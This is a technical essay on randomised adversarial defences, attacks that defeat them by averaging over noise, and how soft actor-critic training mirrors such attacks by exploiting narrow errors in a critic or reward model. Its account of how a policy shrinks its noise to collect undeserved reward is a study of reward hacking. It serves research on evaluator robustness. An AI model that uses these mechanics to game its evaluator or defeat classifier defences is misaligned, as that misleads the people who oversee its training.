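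The case for randomisation is stronger with more than two classes. Suppose three equally common pictures belong to three different classes. The attacker can turn any two of them into the same picture, but can't do this with all three. A deterministic classifier must give each shared picture a single label, so the attacker can always fool it about at least one of the two originals. At most one of the three is therefore safe, and the risk is at least ⅔. A randomised classifier can give each of the two candidate labels half the time, which lowers the risk to ½. A vote or threshold can't match this because it makes the classifier deterministic. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study the multiclass problem in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, and conclude in their abstract that randomisation can play a crucial role there.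 The example doesn't show how often real pictures conflict in this way.

### Smoothing gets its guarantee from the average

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) set out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, relies on averaging alone. For an ordinary classifier $f$, the smoothed classifier $g$ gives the most common answer over noisy copies:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

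Suppose $f$ gives the winning class on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, where $p_A$ is more than half. If an attacker shifts the picture by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but a small shift leaves the new cloud overlapping most of the old one. However badly $f$ behaves, the winning share cannot fall below $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

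$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below 0.64 can change the answer. If $p_A$ is 0.99, the certified length rises to 1.16.

This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows $f$, $\sigma$ and the whole method. The ideal $g$ is deterministic, and randomness comes in only because nobody can compute the average exactly. In practice, the defence polls a limited number of noisy copies and may decline to answer if the vote is close.

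The smoothed classifier still has adversarial examples outside the certified distance, and an attacker can find them by averaging. Salman and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, designed an attack for this purpose. It replaces the vote with the average probability that the network gives to the correct class, $f_y$, and climbs the resulting loss by differentiating through $m$ samples of Gaussian noise:

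$$\hat g=\nabla_{x'}\Big[-\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_y(x'+\eta_i)\Big)\Big]$$

This is nearly the EOT gradient with noise as the transformation, but the average is taken inside the logarithm. Salman and colleagues then used the attack in adversarial training, and the resulting smoothed classifiers had better certified robustness on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 than those from any earlier method. Averaging improved the classifier and also gave the attacker a usable gradient, which the defenders could use for training.

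### Taking away the unpredictability

If a defence works because its noise is unpredictable, it should fail once the noise is the same every time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues tested this on three defences in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). They reset the random seed before every prediction, then attacked the random and fixed-seed versions with PGD on CIFAR-10.

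For randomised smoothing, the fixed-seed and random versions had the same accuracy once each prediction used about five noisy copies, compared with 100 in the original method. This was surprising because fixing the seed invalidates the certificate. The vote is no longer a fair sample of the noise, and an attacker can tailor the picture to the particular copies. In practice, PGD gained almost nothing from doing so. Lucas and colleagues attribute the defence's robustness to *self-ensembling*, which means combining several predictions made close to the original picture.

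Another defence adds noise to the picture and then refines it with an *energy-based model*, a network that scores how closely an input resembles the training data. The random and fixed-seed versions were almost equally robust at all four perturbation sizes tested, whether the defence used one, two or five noisy copies. The robustness seems to come from the refinement step, which is deterministic.

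DiffPure, the diffusion purifier, was the only one of the three to lose much robust accuracy without randomness, falling from 88% to 67% when its noise pattern was fixed. Alternating between two patterns brought accuracy back to 83%, and rotating among three matched the fully random version, even though three known patterns add little unpredictability. A likely explanation is that an attack on one pattern can overfit to it, much as the attack on random resizing overfitted to 21 patterns, and that having to work on two or three patterns prevents this.

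These DiffPure figures come from AutoAttack's PGD and are far above the 46.84% that Lee and Kim measured with better gradients, so they are better evidence about the difference between the versions than about how robust DiffPure is. A weak attack could also hide a difference, because a stronger one might make more use of knowing the noise.

A fixed seed also makes a defence easier to check. Lucas and colleagues take a slice of one to six dimensions through the space of possible pictures, test every point on a grid within it, and compare the result with PGD in the same slice. They tested k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that others had already broken. The grid search found 95% of the pictures that any of the methods had shown to be vulnerable, while PGD with a single start found 63%. On an undefended network, PGD with a single start found 92%. PGD's shortfall on the defended network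 showed that the defence was obscuring its gradients. Randomness would make this comparison less reliable, because the result at a grid point could change on the next try.

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) re-tested five random defences that earlier researchers had broken with EOT. It left the defences random but removed the averaging from the attack, using ordinary PGD with one random draw per step and usually more steps or smaller ones. The attack had a 100% success rate against stochastic activation pruning after 500 steps and against random resizing after 200. Its success rates against the other three were between 96% and 99%. None of these attacks needed more gradient calculations than the original EOT attack. PGD averages over the draws across its steps, so the unpredictability of most of these defences had never been much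 of an obstacle.

Unpredictable noise defeats attacks that barely succeed. In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) added random noise to finished adversarial examples. For one strong adversarially trained network, this raised accuracy from 66.7% to 78.8% against an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that works, but only from 69.2% to 69.3% against PGD. When they counted a picture as lost if any of nine attacks succeeded, the noise raised accuracy only from 66.15% to 66.24%. Randomness also still hinders attackers who can see only the classifier's outputs, as Lucas and colleagues and Gao (in conference slides) both note.

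### Repeated tries favour the attacker

Unpredictability can also make a defence worse. Suppose a randomised classifier gets a particular adversarial picture right with probability $p$, and the attacker submits the same picture $N$ times. If every prediction uses a fresh, independent draw, the probability that all $N$ answers are right is

$$p\times p\times\cdots\times p=p^N.$$

With a fixed seed, a classifier gives the same answer on every try. If that seed was drawn at random, the answer is right with probability $p$, however many tries the attacker makes. If the classifier instead draws a new seed for each try, all $N$ answers are right with probability $p^N$. This is less than $p$ whenever $p$ is between 0 and 1 and $N$ is at least 2, so redrawing the seed does worse on average. For example, a classifier that redraws its seed and is right 95% of the time has only about an 8% chance of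 being right on all of 50 tries.

Lucas and colleagues call this the *Nag Factor*, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. They state the inequality for each picture, which is slightly too strong, because a fixed seed may get a certain picture wrong every time while the random version might get it right over a few tries. The inequality does hold on average over pictures or seeds.

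The experiment classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture and grouped the results into votes. The random version of smoothing was less robust than the fixed-seed version at every vote size, including the original 100. The attacker only needed to know whether the last try had worked, and did not have to improve the picture between tries or know anything about the network.

How much this matters depends on what a single success is worth to the attacker. Someone trying to get a banned image past a filter needs to succeed only once, but Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure the long-run error rate, which repeated tries do not change.

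### Noise has a cost, and a vote can cancel its effect

Gao and colleagues also show that a random defence can appear to gain robustness by making the classifier less accurate. Their example has two equally common classes, and each input is a single number. Inputs from one class are centred on −1 and inputs from the other on +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier picks the class by the sign of the input. The defence adds Gaussian noise with a mean of 1 before classification. The table shows the results of their formulas for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can move the input by 0.5.

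| Classifier | Right without attack | Right under attack | Share of right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise added, boundary moved to suit it | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| The same, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which rises when noise is added. But the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under attack falls from 69.1% to 60.9%. The last column rises only because the noise already causes many of the errors that the attacker would otherwise have caused. Adapting the classifier to the noise recovers some accuracy and loses some of the apparent robustness. A majority vote recovers the rest of the accuracy, and the last row is identical to the first. Gao and colleagues prove that, throughout their setting,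 the noise provides less protection the less it affects the classifier's answers.

In smoothing, a majority vote over noisy copies makes a neural network more robust, but it achieves nothing for Gao and colleagues' classifier because the vote averages a different kind of function. Their classifier has a single boundary with a wide region on each side, so averaging over symmetrical noise leaves the boundary where it was. A neural network may also have small pockets of wrong answers close to a picture, and the noisy copies that land outside a pocket can outvote the few that land in it.

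## Is the soft actor-critic update the same calculation as that attack?

The soft actor-critic (SAC) update is the same calculation for the mean of the policy's actions, but not for their spread. SAC moves the mean action along the critic's gradient, averaged over the policy's noise. An expectation-over-transformation (EOT) attacker would compute the same kind of average against a classifier that adds Gaussian noise to its input. But the designer of such a classifier chooses the noise in advance, whereas SAC learns the noise scale by gradient ascent on the same critic. Without an entropy bonus, the ascent shrinks the noise whenever the policy is centered on a peak of the critic.

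### From noise to action to gradient

SAC stores past experience in a *replay buffer* and updates the policy on states drawn from it. For each state $s$, the policy network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a noise scale $\sigma$, with one entry per action dimension. The algorithm then draws standard Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ and computes the action:

$$u=\mu_\theta(s)+\sigma_\theta(s)\,\varepsilon,\qquad a=\tanh(u)$$

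A Gaussian has no upper or lower limit, but motors do, so the tanh squeezes every component of the action into the range from −1 to 1. The update raises the following objective, averaged over the states in the batch:

$$J_s(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

This is the critic's expected score plus the entropy bonus. Haarnoja and colleagues chose the pathwise gradient over the score-function gradient because the critic is differentiable and the pathwise estimate varies less. By the chain rule, the critic's part of the gradient is

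$$\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)=\sum_i \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a_i}\,(1-a_i^2)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\mu_i+\varepsilon_i\nabla_\theta\sigma_i\big).$$

From right to left, the factors give the effect of the weights on the mean and noise scale, the effect of the tanh, and the critic's response to a change in the action. The middle factor is close to 1 for small actions and falls to 0.02 at an action of 0.99, so the critic has little influence on an action already near its limit.

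Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an older algorithm, has no noise in this step. Its policy outputs a single action $\mu_\theta(s)$, and its update uses the critic's slope at exactly that action:

$$\nabla_\theta J_s=\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\,\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)$$

A DDPG agent adds noise to its actions while it gathers data, and this noise affects what the critic learns. But the policy update ignores the smoothing that the noise would produce, as Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies*. The policy still follows the gradient of the unsmoothed critic.

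Sampling inside the update does not depend on the entropy bonus. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), their first paper on the algorithm, relates the algorithm to SVG(0), an earlier method that also trains a random policy through a critic but maximises only expected return.

### The mean follows the EOT gradient

Leave out the squashing and the bonus for a moment. The noise has the same distribution whatever the mean is, so the derivative can move inside the average:

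$$\nabla_\mu\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[Q(s,\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla_a Q(s,\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]$$

This is the EOT identity, $\nabla_x\mathbb{E}_t f(t(x))=\mathbb{E}_t\nabla_x f(t(x))$, where $f$ is the critic, $x$ is the mean action, and the transformation $t$ is adding Gaussian noise.

The identity still holds after squashing, because the tanh can count as an extra first layer of the critic. However, squashing gives the entropy bonus a small influence on the mean. Without squashing, the bonus would not move the mean, because the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its spread. With squashing, $-\alpha\log\pi$ contains a term $\alpha\log(1-\tanh^2 u_i)$ for each component, whose derivative is $-2\alpha a_i$. The bonus therefore pulls the mean towards the middle of the action range, with a strength that does not depend on the critic.

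The average on the left-hand side of the identity is the *smoothed evaluator*, which takes a mean action and returns the critic's score averaged over the action noise. Nachum and colleagues trained a network to estimate it directly. The gradient for the policy's mean then has the same form as DDPG's gradient for a deterministic policy, with the smoothed evaluator in place of the raw critic. So the update moves a random policy's mean toward actions that the smoothed evaluator scores higher.

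Averaging over the action noise leaves an ordinary deterministic function, as it does with a smoothed classifier. *Stochastic Security* (2020) says testers should attack that function. The optimiser can follow the smoothed function's slope, so any protection that action noise gives a critic must come from the function's shape.

### Why one noise draw per state is enough

The EOT attacks described earlier mostly averaged 10 to 40 draws at each step, while SAC makes one draw per state. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction*, write SAC's gradient as an integral over both states and noise, then give the algorithm's estimate, which replaces the inner integral over noise with a single draw.

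The averaging happens across steps, as in the one-draw attacks by Gao and colleagues. Haarnoja and colleagues use 256 states per update and a learning rate of 0.0003, so the policy changes little from one update to the next. A thousand updates use 256,000 noise draws to maximize nearly the same function, and the errors largely cancel.

An attacker, however, can use every draw on one picture. SAC's buffer holds a million steps of experience, and the algorithm makes one update per step. If it samples the buffer uniformly, it draws each stored state about 256 times before newer data replace it, and those draws are spread over a million updates in which the policy and the critic both change. Most of the averaging for any one state must therefore come from updates on similar states, since the policy uses the same weights for all of them. An exploit that works across many states is averaged over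 far more draws than one that works in a single state.

Following a function's gradient also takes fewer random draws than estimating its value. *Stochastic Security* averages about 150 runs of its defence to determine whether an attack has succeeded. One draw per state can train a policy well, but estimating the policy's smoothed score in a given state takes many more.

Li and colleagues criticise a different part of the estimate. SAC samples states from the replay buffer, but the exact gradient requires states the current policy would visit. Correcting the resulting bias improved performance in their experiments. The comparison with EOT still holds, because the bias changes how much weight each state gets and not the averaging over noise within a state.

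### What matches and what does not

The table sets the two calculations side by side, for a classifier whose defence is added Gaussian noise.

| | EOT attack | SAC update of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Function held fixed during a step | Classifier | Critic |
| Quantity to increase | Probability of a wrong class | Estimated return |
| What changes | Pixels of one picture | Mean actions, through the policy's weights |
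| Source of randomness | Noise added to the picture | Noise added to the mean action |
| Function climbed | Classifier's output averaged over the noise | Smoothed critic |
| Draws per step | Usually 10 to 40 for one picture | One for each of 256 states |

SAC also lacks an attacker's limit on the size of the change. The tanh confines the action to a box, but the box covers the whole range of legal actions rather than a small neighbourhood of a trusted action.

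This matters because the guarantee behind randomised smoothing covers only short distances. It applies to any evaluator whose scores lie between 0 and 1. If the smoothed score at one mean action is 0.01, it cannot exceed ½ at any mean action within $2.33\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.1$, and ignoring the squashing, that distance is 0.23 in an action range 2 wide. The bound permits almost any score further away, and training can move the mean there.

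*Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, 2026) derives a different kind of guarantee for SAC, based on the size of the critic's errors. Suppose the critic is wrong by at most $\epsilon_Q$ for every state and action, and an update does not lower the objective in any state according to that critic. Then the policy's true value, including the entropy bonus, falls by at most $2\epsilon_Q/(1-\gamma)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ sets the weight of later rewards. With the usual $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 20. This is the worst case, and ordinary updates may do far better. But the bound does not include the noise scale, so it gives a noisier policy no better guarantee.

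Unlike the classifier under attack, the critic changes during training. New data can correct an error, but the error may spread first. SAC trains the critic's estimate for one state towards the reward received plus a discounted value for the next state. It computes that value from the critic's own score for an action the policy samples there. If that action is overrated, the target for the previous action goes up too, by as much as 99% of the error.

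A frozen reward model gets no corrections, so in this respect the image generator that Kim and Sim studied resembles the EOT attack more closely than SAC does.

The noise also has a different purpose. Haarnoja and colleagues wanted the policy to explore widely and to keep several nearly equal ways of doing a task. They also cite earlier work that found maximum-entropy policies robust to model and estimation errors, so protection was one of their reasons. But they did not choose the noise to hinder an optimiser or match its scale to the size of the critic's errors; the algorithm sets the scale during training.

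### The noise scale follows the critic's curvature

To see how it does so, take a single action dimension and leave out the squashing and the bonus. Differentiating the average score with respect to $\sigma$ gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[Q(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\varepsilon\,Q'(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\big].$$

For standard Gaussian noise, integration by parts shows that $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\,g(\varepsilon)]=\mathbb{E}[g'(\varepsilon)]$ for any reasonably smooth function $g$. Here $g(\varepsilon)=Q'(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)$, whose derivative is $\sigma Q''(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)$. The gradient is therefore $\sigma$ times the average second derivative of the critic. With several action dimensions that share one $\sigma$, the second derivatives add up to the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

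$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[Q(s,\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]=\sigma\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\operatorname{tr}\nabla_a^2Q(s,\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]$$

Nachum and colleagues prove more generally that the derivative of the smoothed value with respect to the noise covariance is half the smoothed value's Hessian.

Near the top of a peak, the critic's second derivative is negative, so training reduces $\sigma$. Near the bottom of a valley, training increases $\sigma$. If the peak is a parabola with curvature $c$, so that $Q=-\tfrac12c(a-a^*)^2$, the gradient with respect to $\sigma$ is $-c\sigma$. Small steps along this gradient shrink $\sigma$ exponentially towards zero, and a sharper peak makes it shrink faster.

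In the first section's narrow-strip example, a policy with $\sigma=0.1$ collected only 0.8 of the 10 undeserved points on average. If $\sigma$ fell to 0.01, the policy would collect 6.8 points, and at 0.005 it would collect 9.5.

The noise can also grow on the way to a peak. For a bell-shaped peak of width $w$, the smoothed critic curves upwards wherever the mean is more than $\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}$ from the centre. If a policy has $\sigma=0.1$ and its mean is 0.3 from a very narrow peak, this curvature pushes the noise wider, which makes the policy sample the peak more often. Once the mean is within that distance, the curvature changes sign and the noise shrinks. The push is weak when the peak is narrow, and curvature elsewhere in the critic may outweigh it, but learned noise can help a policy find an exploit and then narrow around it.

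The entropy bonus stops the noise from vanishing. In each dimension the entropy is $\log\sigma$ plus a constant, so the bonus adds $\alpha/\sigma$ to the gradient. At a peak with curvature $c$, the two forces balance when

$$-c\sigma+\frac{\alpha}{\sigma}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{\alpha}{c}.$$

At a temperature of 0.1, the noise scale settles at 0.1 for a curvature of 10, and at 0.01 for a curvature of 1,000.

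The same answer follows from a formula that Chen gives for SAC's objective. Maximising the objective in one state is equivalent to bringing the policy as close as possible to a target distribution proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a parabolic peak, the target is itself a Gaussian with variance $\alpha/c$.

So the noise is smallest where the critic is sharpest, which is where a narrow error would need the most noise to blur it. Consider a bell-shaped error of height $h$ and width $w$ on an otherwise flat critic. Its curvature at the top is $h/w^2$, and for a peak that is tall compared with the temperature, the noise scale settles near

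$$\sigma\approx w\sqrt{\alpha/h}.$$

With $h=10$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the noise scale is a tenth of the error's width, and the policy would collect 9.95 of the 10 undeserved points on average. An error a hundred times narrower would give the same average, because the noise would shrink by the same factor. This assumes the policy has already settled on the peak, and a very narrow peak is harder to find.

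Haarnoja and colleagues usually let the algorithm adjust the temperature so that the policy's entropy meets a target of −1 per action dimension. Without squashing, this corresponds to a noise scale $\sigma$ of about 0.09. But the target applies to the average over states. If $\sigma$ fell to a tenth of that value in one state out of ten, an increase from 0.09 to 0.115 in the others would keep the average entropy on target. They designed the constraint this way so that the policy could act almost deterministically where good and bad actions are clearly distinct. The critic's scores determine where that happens, so a sharp error in them has the same effect as a real difference between actions.

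### Avoiding the evaluator's gradient hides nothing

Language models choose discrete words, so training them on a reward model usually uses the score-function gradient. One might hope this removes the resemblance to a gradient-based attack.

It does not, because the score-function gradient, like the pathwise one, estimates the slope of the smoothed evaluator. For a Gaussian policy, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $\varepsilon/\sigma$. The integration by parts used above then gives

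$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[Q(s,\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla_aQ(s,\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\big].$$

The left-hand side uses only the evaluator's scores, while the right-hand side uses only its gradient. With enough samples, both methods push the mean in the same direction, towards the same exploits. Hiding the evaluator's gradient from the training algorithm can slow the policy down, as randomised defences slowed down attackers who saw only a classifier's outputs, but it doesn't change the smoothed evaluator.

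The slowdown depends on the policy's noise scale, $\sigma$. The score-function estimate divides by $\sigma$, so for a given spread of scores it gets noisier as $\sigma$ shrinks. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) prove an upper bound on its variance that grows with the number of time steps and the number of dimensions, and in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. Unlike this bound, the variance of the pathwise estimate depends on how steep the evaluator is, so the pathwise estimate can be the noisier of the two where slopes are extreme.

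### With few samples, the two estimators can part ways

The equality also needs a continuous evaluator. Suh and colleagues illustrate this with a step function, which is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, so every pathwise sample is zero. But the smoothed step has a positive gradient, so the pathwise estimate is wrong however many samples it uses. It also looks perfectly precise, because the samples all agree. The score-function estimate is correct on average because it compares scores on the two sides of the step.

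The strip of undeserved reward between 1.99 and 2.01 has two such steps. Suppose the evaluator is flat apart from these steps, and a policy has mean 1.8 and $\sigma=0.1$. The smoothed score then rises towards the strip at about 2.2 points per unit of action. A score-function update picks up this slope from the occasional sample that lands in the strip, but a pathwise update never does.

A critic made of ordinary network layers has no jumps, but it can have very steep edges. Suppose each edge of the strip is a ramp 0.001 wide. The pathwise estimate is now correct on average, but only about one draw in 900 lands on a ramp, where the slope is 10,000 points per unit up or down. About three times out of four, a batch of 256 draws misses both ramps, and the estimate is exactly zero with no visible spread across the draws. The same batch has a 94% chance of including at least one action inside the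 strip, which is enough for the score-function update.

Suh and colleagues use the term *empirical bias* for this problem, in which an estimator that is unbiased in theory appears precise but is wrong in most samples of realistic size. They studied it in *differentiable simulators*, programs that model physical systems and also compute the derivatives of the outcome. Collisions and friction create steps and steep ramps in that outcome.

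In one of their tasks, a thrown ball had to transfer as much angular momentum as possible to a pivoting bar. The transfer increases as the aim approaches a certain point, but past that point the ball misses the bar. Pathwise training followed the gradient too far and never recovered. Score-function training used samples that had missed the bar, and it settled a safe distance short of that point. More samples would not have brought pathwise training to the same aim, because the two methods were in effect maximizing different functions.

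When an evaluator has narrow errors, an algorithm that uses pathwise gradients, such as SAC, may overlook a thin spike of undeserved reward that a score-function method would find. It may also overlook a thin but genuine drop in reward and drive the policy into it. Neither outcome is dependable protection, because more draws or a slightly wider ramp would restore the missing signal.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the 2022 experiments and confirmed that pathwise training stalls in several tasks with discontinuities. In one task, where two blocks collide stiffly, they had expected bias but found that variance was the problem.

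They then tested three standard control tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart, a hopping robot, and a four-legged robot called Ant. For the two robots, they made the simulated contacts 50 and 10 times stiffer than in earlier work, to provoke the problem. Score-function training did worse than pathwise training on the pole and better on the hopper, and both struggled on Ant. A mixture of the two estimates, which gave more weight at each time step to whichever varied less, did best on both robots, although it had no mechanism for detecting discontinuities. The method of Suh and colleagues has one, but even after tuning it did no better than a simple variance-weighted mixture. Onoda and colleagues conclude that variance was the main obstacle in these tasks and that empirical bias played a minimal part.

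All of these experiments differentiate through simulated physics, and none tests a learned evaluator. The variance should be a smaller problem for SAC, because its policy update differentiates a single evaluation of the critic, whereas some of the simulator tasks run for 200 time steps. Whether SAC misses a narrow error therefore depends mostly on how steep the error's edges are relative to the spread of the actions.

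## Which errors in a critic or reward model does action noise remove?

Action noise removes errors that average out over the spread of sampled actions. A narrow spike mostly disappears because most samples miss it. A wide error remains, and an error that adds a steady slope remains however strong the noise is. Noise also averages the true reward, so it can erase a narrow peak whose high score is correct. If the policy learns its own noise scale, it can shrink the noise, and narrow errors can return.

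### How much a bump shrinks

Written as an integral, the smoothed evaluator is the evaluator blurred by the Gaussian density of the noise:

$$\tilde f(\mu)=\int f(a)\,\mathcal{N}(a;\mu,\sigma^2I)\,da$$

Suppose the evaluator's error is a bell-shaped bump of height $h$ and width $w$, centred on the action $a^*$ in a $d$-dimensional action space:

$$h\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert a-a^*\rVert^2}{2w^2}\Big)$$

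Up to a constant factor, this is a Gaussian density with standard deviation $w$. Blurring it with Gaussian noise is like adding two independent Gaussian variables, so the variances add up and the width grows to $\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}$. The volume under the bump stays the same, so the bump has to get lower as it spreads. Its new height is

$$h\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}}\right)^{d}.$$

Because of the exponent, the same noise flattens a bump much more in higher dimensions. With $\sigma=0.1$, a bump of width 0.3 keeps 95% of its height in one dimension, 73% in six, and almost nothing in a thousand. To keep half its height in a thousand dimensions, a bump must be about 27 times as wide as the noise scale.

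This makes noise look like an excellent filter for evaluators that score large outputs. But the formula assumes that the error is equally narrow in every direction. If the error has its own width $w_i$ in each direction, the height becomes

$$h\prod_{i=1}^{d}\frac{w_i}{\sqrt{w_i^2+\sigma^2}},$$

and every direction in which the error is very wide contributes a factor close to 1. Take an error that depends on only one direction in the action space and has width 0.1 along it. At $\sigma=0.1$ it keeps 71% of its height, whether the action has one dimension or a thousand.

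Errors can also be ripples across the whole action range. Averaging over the noise turns a wave $\cos(ka)$ into $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}\cos(k\mu)$, which has the same wavelength but a smaller amplitude. At $\sigma=0.1$, a ripple with a wavelength of 0.2 keeps 0.7% of its amplitude, and one with a wavelength of 1 keeps 82%.

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, therefore describe a Gaussian policy as a low-pass filter, which lets slow variation through and blocks fast variation. They show that the smoothed score obeys the heat equation, with the mean action as position and the noise variance as time. Adding noise works like letting heat spread along a metal bar, where small hot spots fade first. (Their formula for the fading of a wave lacks the factor ½ that their own heat equation implies.)

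### A spike against a good region

Suppose the action is a number between 0 and 10. Actions from 2 to 4 are good, and the evaluator correctly scores them 2. It mistakenly scores actions from 7.95 to 8.05 as 10, and it scores all other actions 0. Without noise, the highest-scoring policy outputs 8 and scores 10.

With uniform noise of width 1, a policy centred on $c$ is equally likely to take any action between $c-\tfrac12$ and $c+\tfrac12$. A policy centred on the spike hits it a tenth of the time and averages 1 point. A policy centred on 3 always lands in the good region and averages 2, so the good region now scores higher. But if the mistake covers all actions from 7.5 to 8.5, a policy centred on 8 always lands in it and still averages 10. The table gives the best average score a policy can get from each region.

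| Noise | Good region | Error of length 0.1 | Error of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed width 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Fixed width 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Fixed width 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Width chosen by the policy | 2 | 10 | 10 |

More noise does not help against the longer error. Once the noise is wider than the good region, widening it further dilutes the scores of the good region and the error in the same proportion. In this example, the good region's score times its length is 4, and an error of length 0.4 has the same product, so no fixed noise width can make the good region beat a longer error.

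Fixed noise changes which policy has the highest score, but training may not find that policy. A policy that starts at 8 with noise of width 1 averages 1 point, and small moves in either direction don't change that average. The gradient is therefore zero, and the policy can stay on the spike even though the good region four units away now scores higher.

The last row of the table shows what happens if the policy can also change the width of its noise. As long as the noise covers the whole spike, the average score there is 1 divided by the width. Halving the width from 1 to 0.5 doubles the score to 2, and narrowing it to 0.1 raises the score to the full 10. Each reduction along the way increases the score, and this example has no reward for staying random, such as an entropy bonus.

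For any Gaussian policy, some less noisy policy scores at least as well. A draw with variance $\sigma^2$ has the same distribution as a draw with smaller variance around a randomly shifted mean. The noisy policy's score is therefore an average of the scores of less noisy policies with different means, and at least one of those scores must be as high as the average.

Wang and colleagues prove a local version. For a single state and an adjustable noise scale, no policy with noise left in it can be a strict local maximum of the smoothed score, so if training settles on a strict local maximum, the policy there must be deterministic. They find this reassuring because engineers usually want a deterministic controller in the end. They assume that the value function is exact, but the proof holds for any bounded function, including a critic with a spike in it.

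The theorem does not apply on a plateau, because a plateau is not a strict maximum and a policy well inside it gains nothing by narrowing. Wang and colleagues also point out that the theorem fails once many states share the same weights, because the gradients from different states may cancel.

### When the higher peak is an error

Nachum and colleagues observed this behavior in a toy task. The reward, a function of one number, had two bell-shaped bumps, and they started the policy's mean on the lower one. DDPG, which uses only the critic's slope at the mean action, stayed there even though its exploration noise was wide enough for the critic to learn about the higher bump.

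The Smoothie algorithm moves the policy's mean to raise the smoothed evaluator's score, and it also adjusts the amount of noise. In a test on a reward function with two bumps, the noise first shrank while the mean was on the lower bump, grew as the mean crossed the valley, then fell almost to zero on the higher bump.

In that task the higher bump was real, so Smoothie had found the better solution. If the higher bump had been an error in the critic, Smoothie would have been exploiting that error, and DDPG would have done better by staying stuck.

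On simulated robots, Smoothie matched or beat DDPG on every task and doubled the average reward on Hopper, a one-legged robot, even though Nachum and colleagues tuned DDPG's exploration noise for each task. The gain was real because the rewards came from the simulator, but it is unclear from this comparison whether smoothing helped by masking the critic's errors or by making peaks of truly high value easier to reach.

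Nachum and colleagues also say smoothing has the advantage that it can remove local optima but never add any. This is true for one action dimension but can fail for two or more. For example, a thin ridge might climb all the way from a low hill to a high one. Without noise, a policy on the low hill can follow the ridge to the top of the high one. Noise flattens the thin ridge before it flattens the hills, which turns the low hill into a separate peak where a policy can get stuck.

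### A steady slope survives any noise

Suppose the evaluator overrates actions more and more in one direction, so that its error is linear, $g\cdot a$. Averaging over zero-mean noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[g\cdot(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]=g\cdot\mu,$$

which is the error at the mean action, as if there were no noise. The gradient is $g$ with or without noise, so the policy moves in the same direction and gains just as much from each step.

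This holds even when the noise is far larger than the move. In 1,000 dimensions, with a gradient $g$ of length 1 and $\sigma=0.5$, the noise vector has a length of about $0.5\times\sqrt{1000}\approx16$. But it points in a random direction, almost at right angles to $g$, so it typically shifts the score by only about 0.5. Moving the policy's mean by a length of 2 along $g$ raises the score by 2 for any given noise draw.

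If $g$ weights all 1,000 components equally, this move changes each component by only 0.06, an eighth of the noise scale, which is hardly noticeable in any single component. But these changes all push the score in the same direction and add up, while the noise across components mostly cancels. The noise outweighs the gain of 2 on only about one draw in 30,000.

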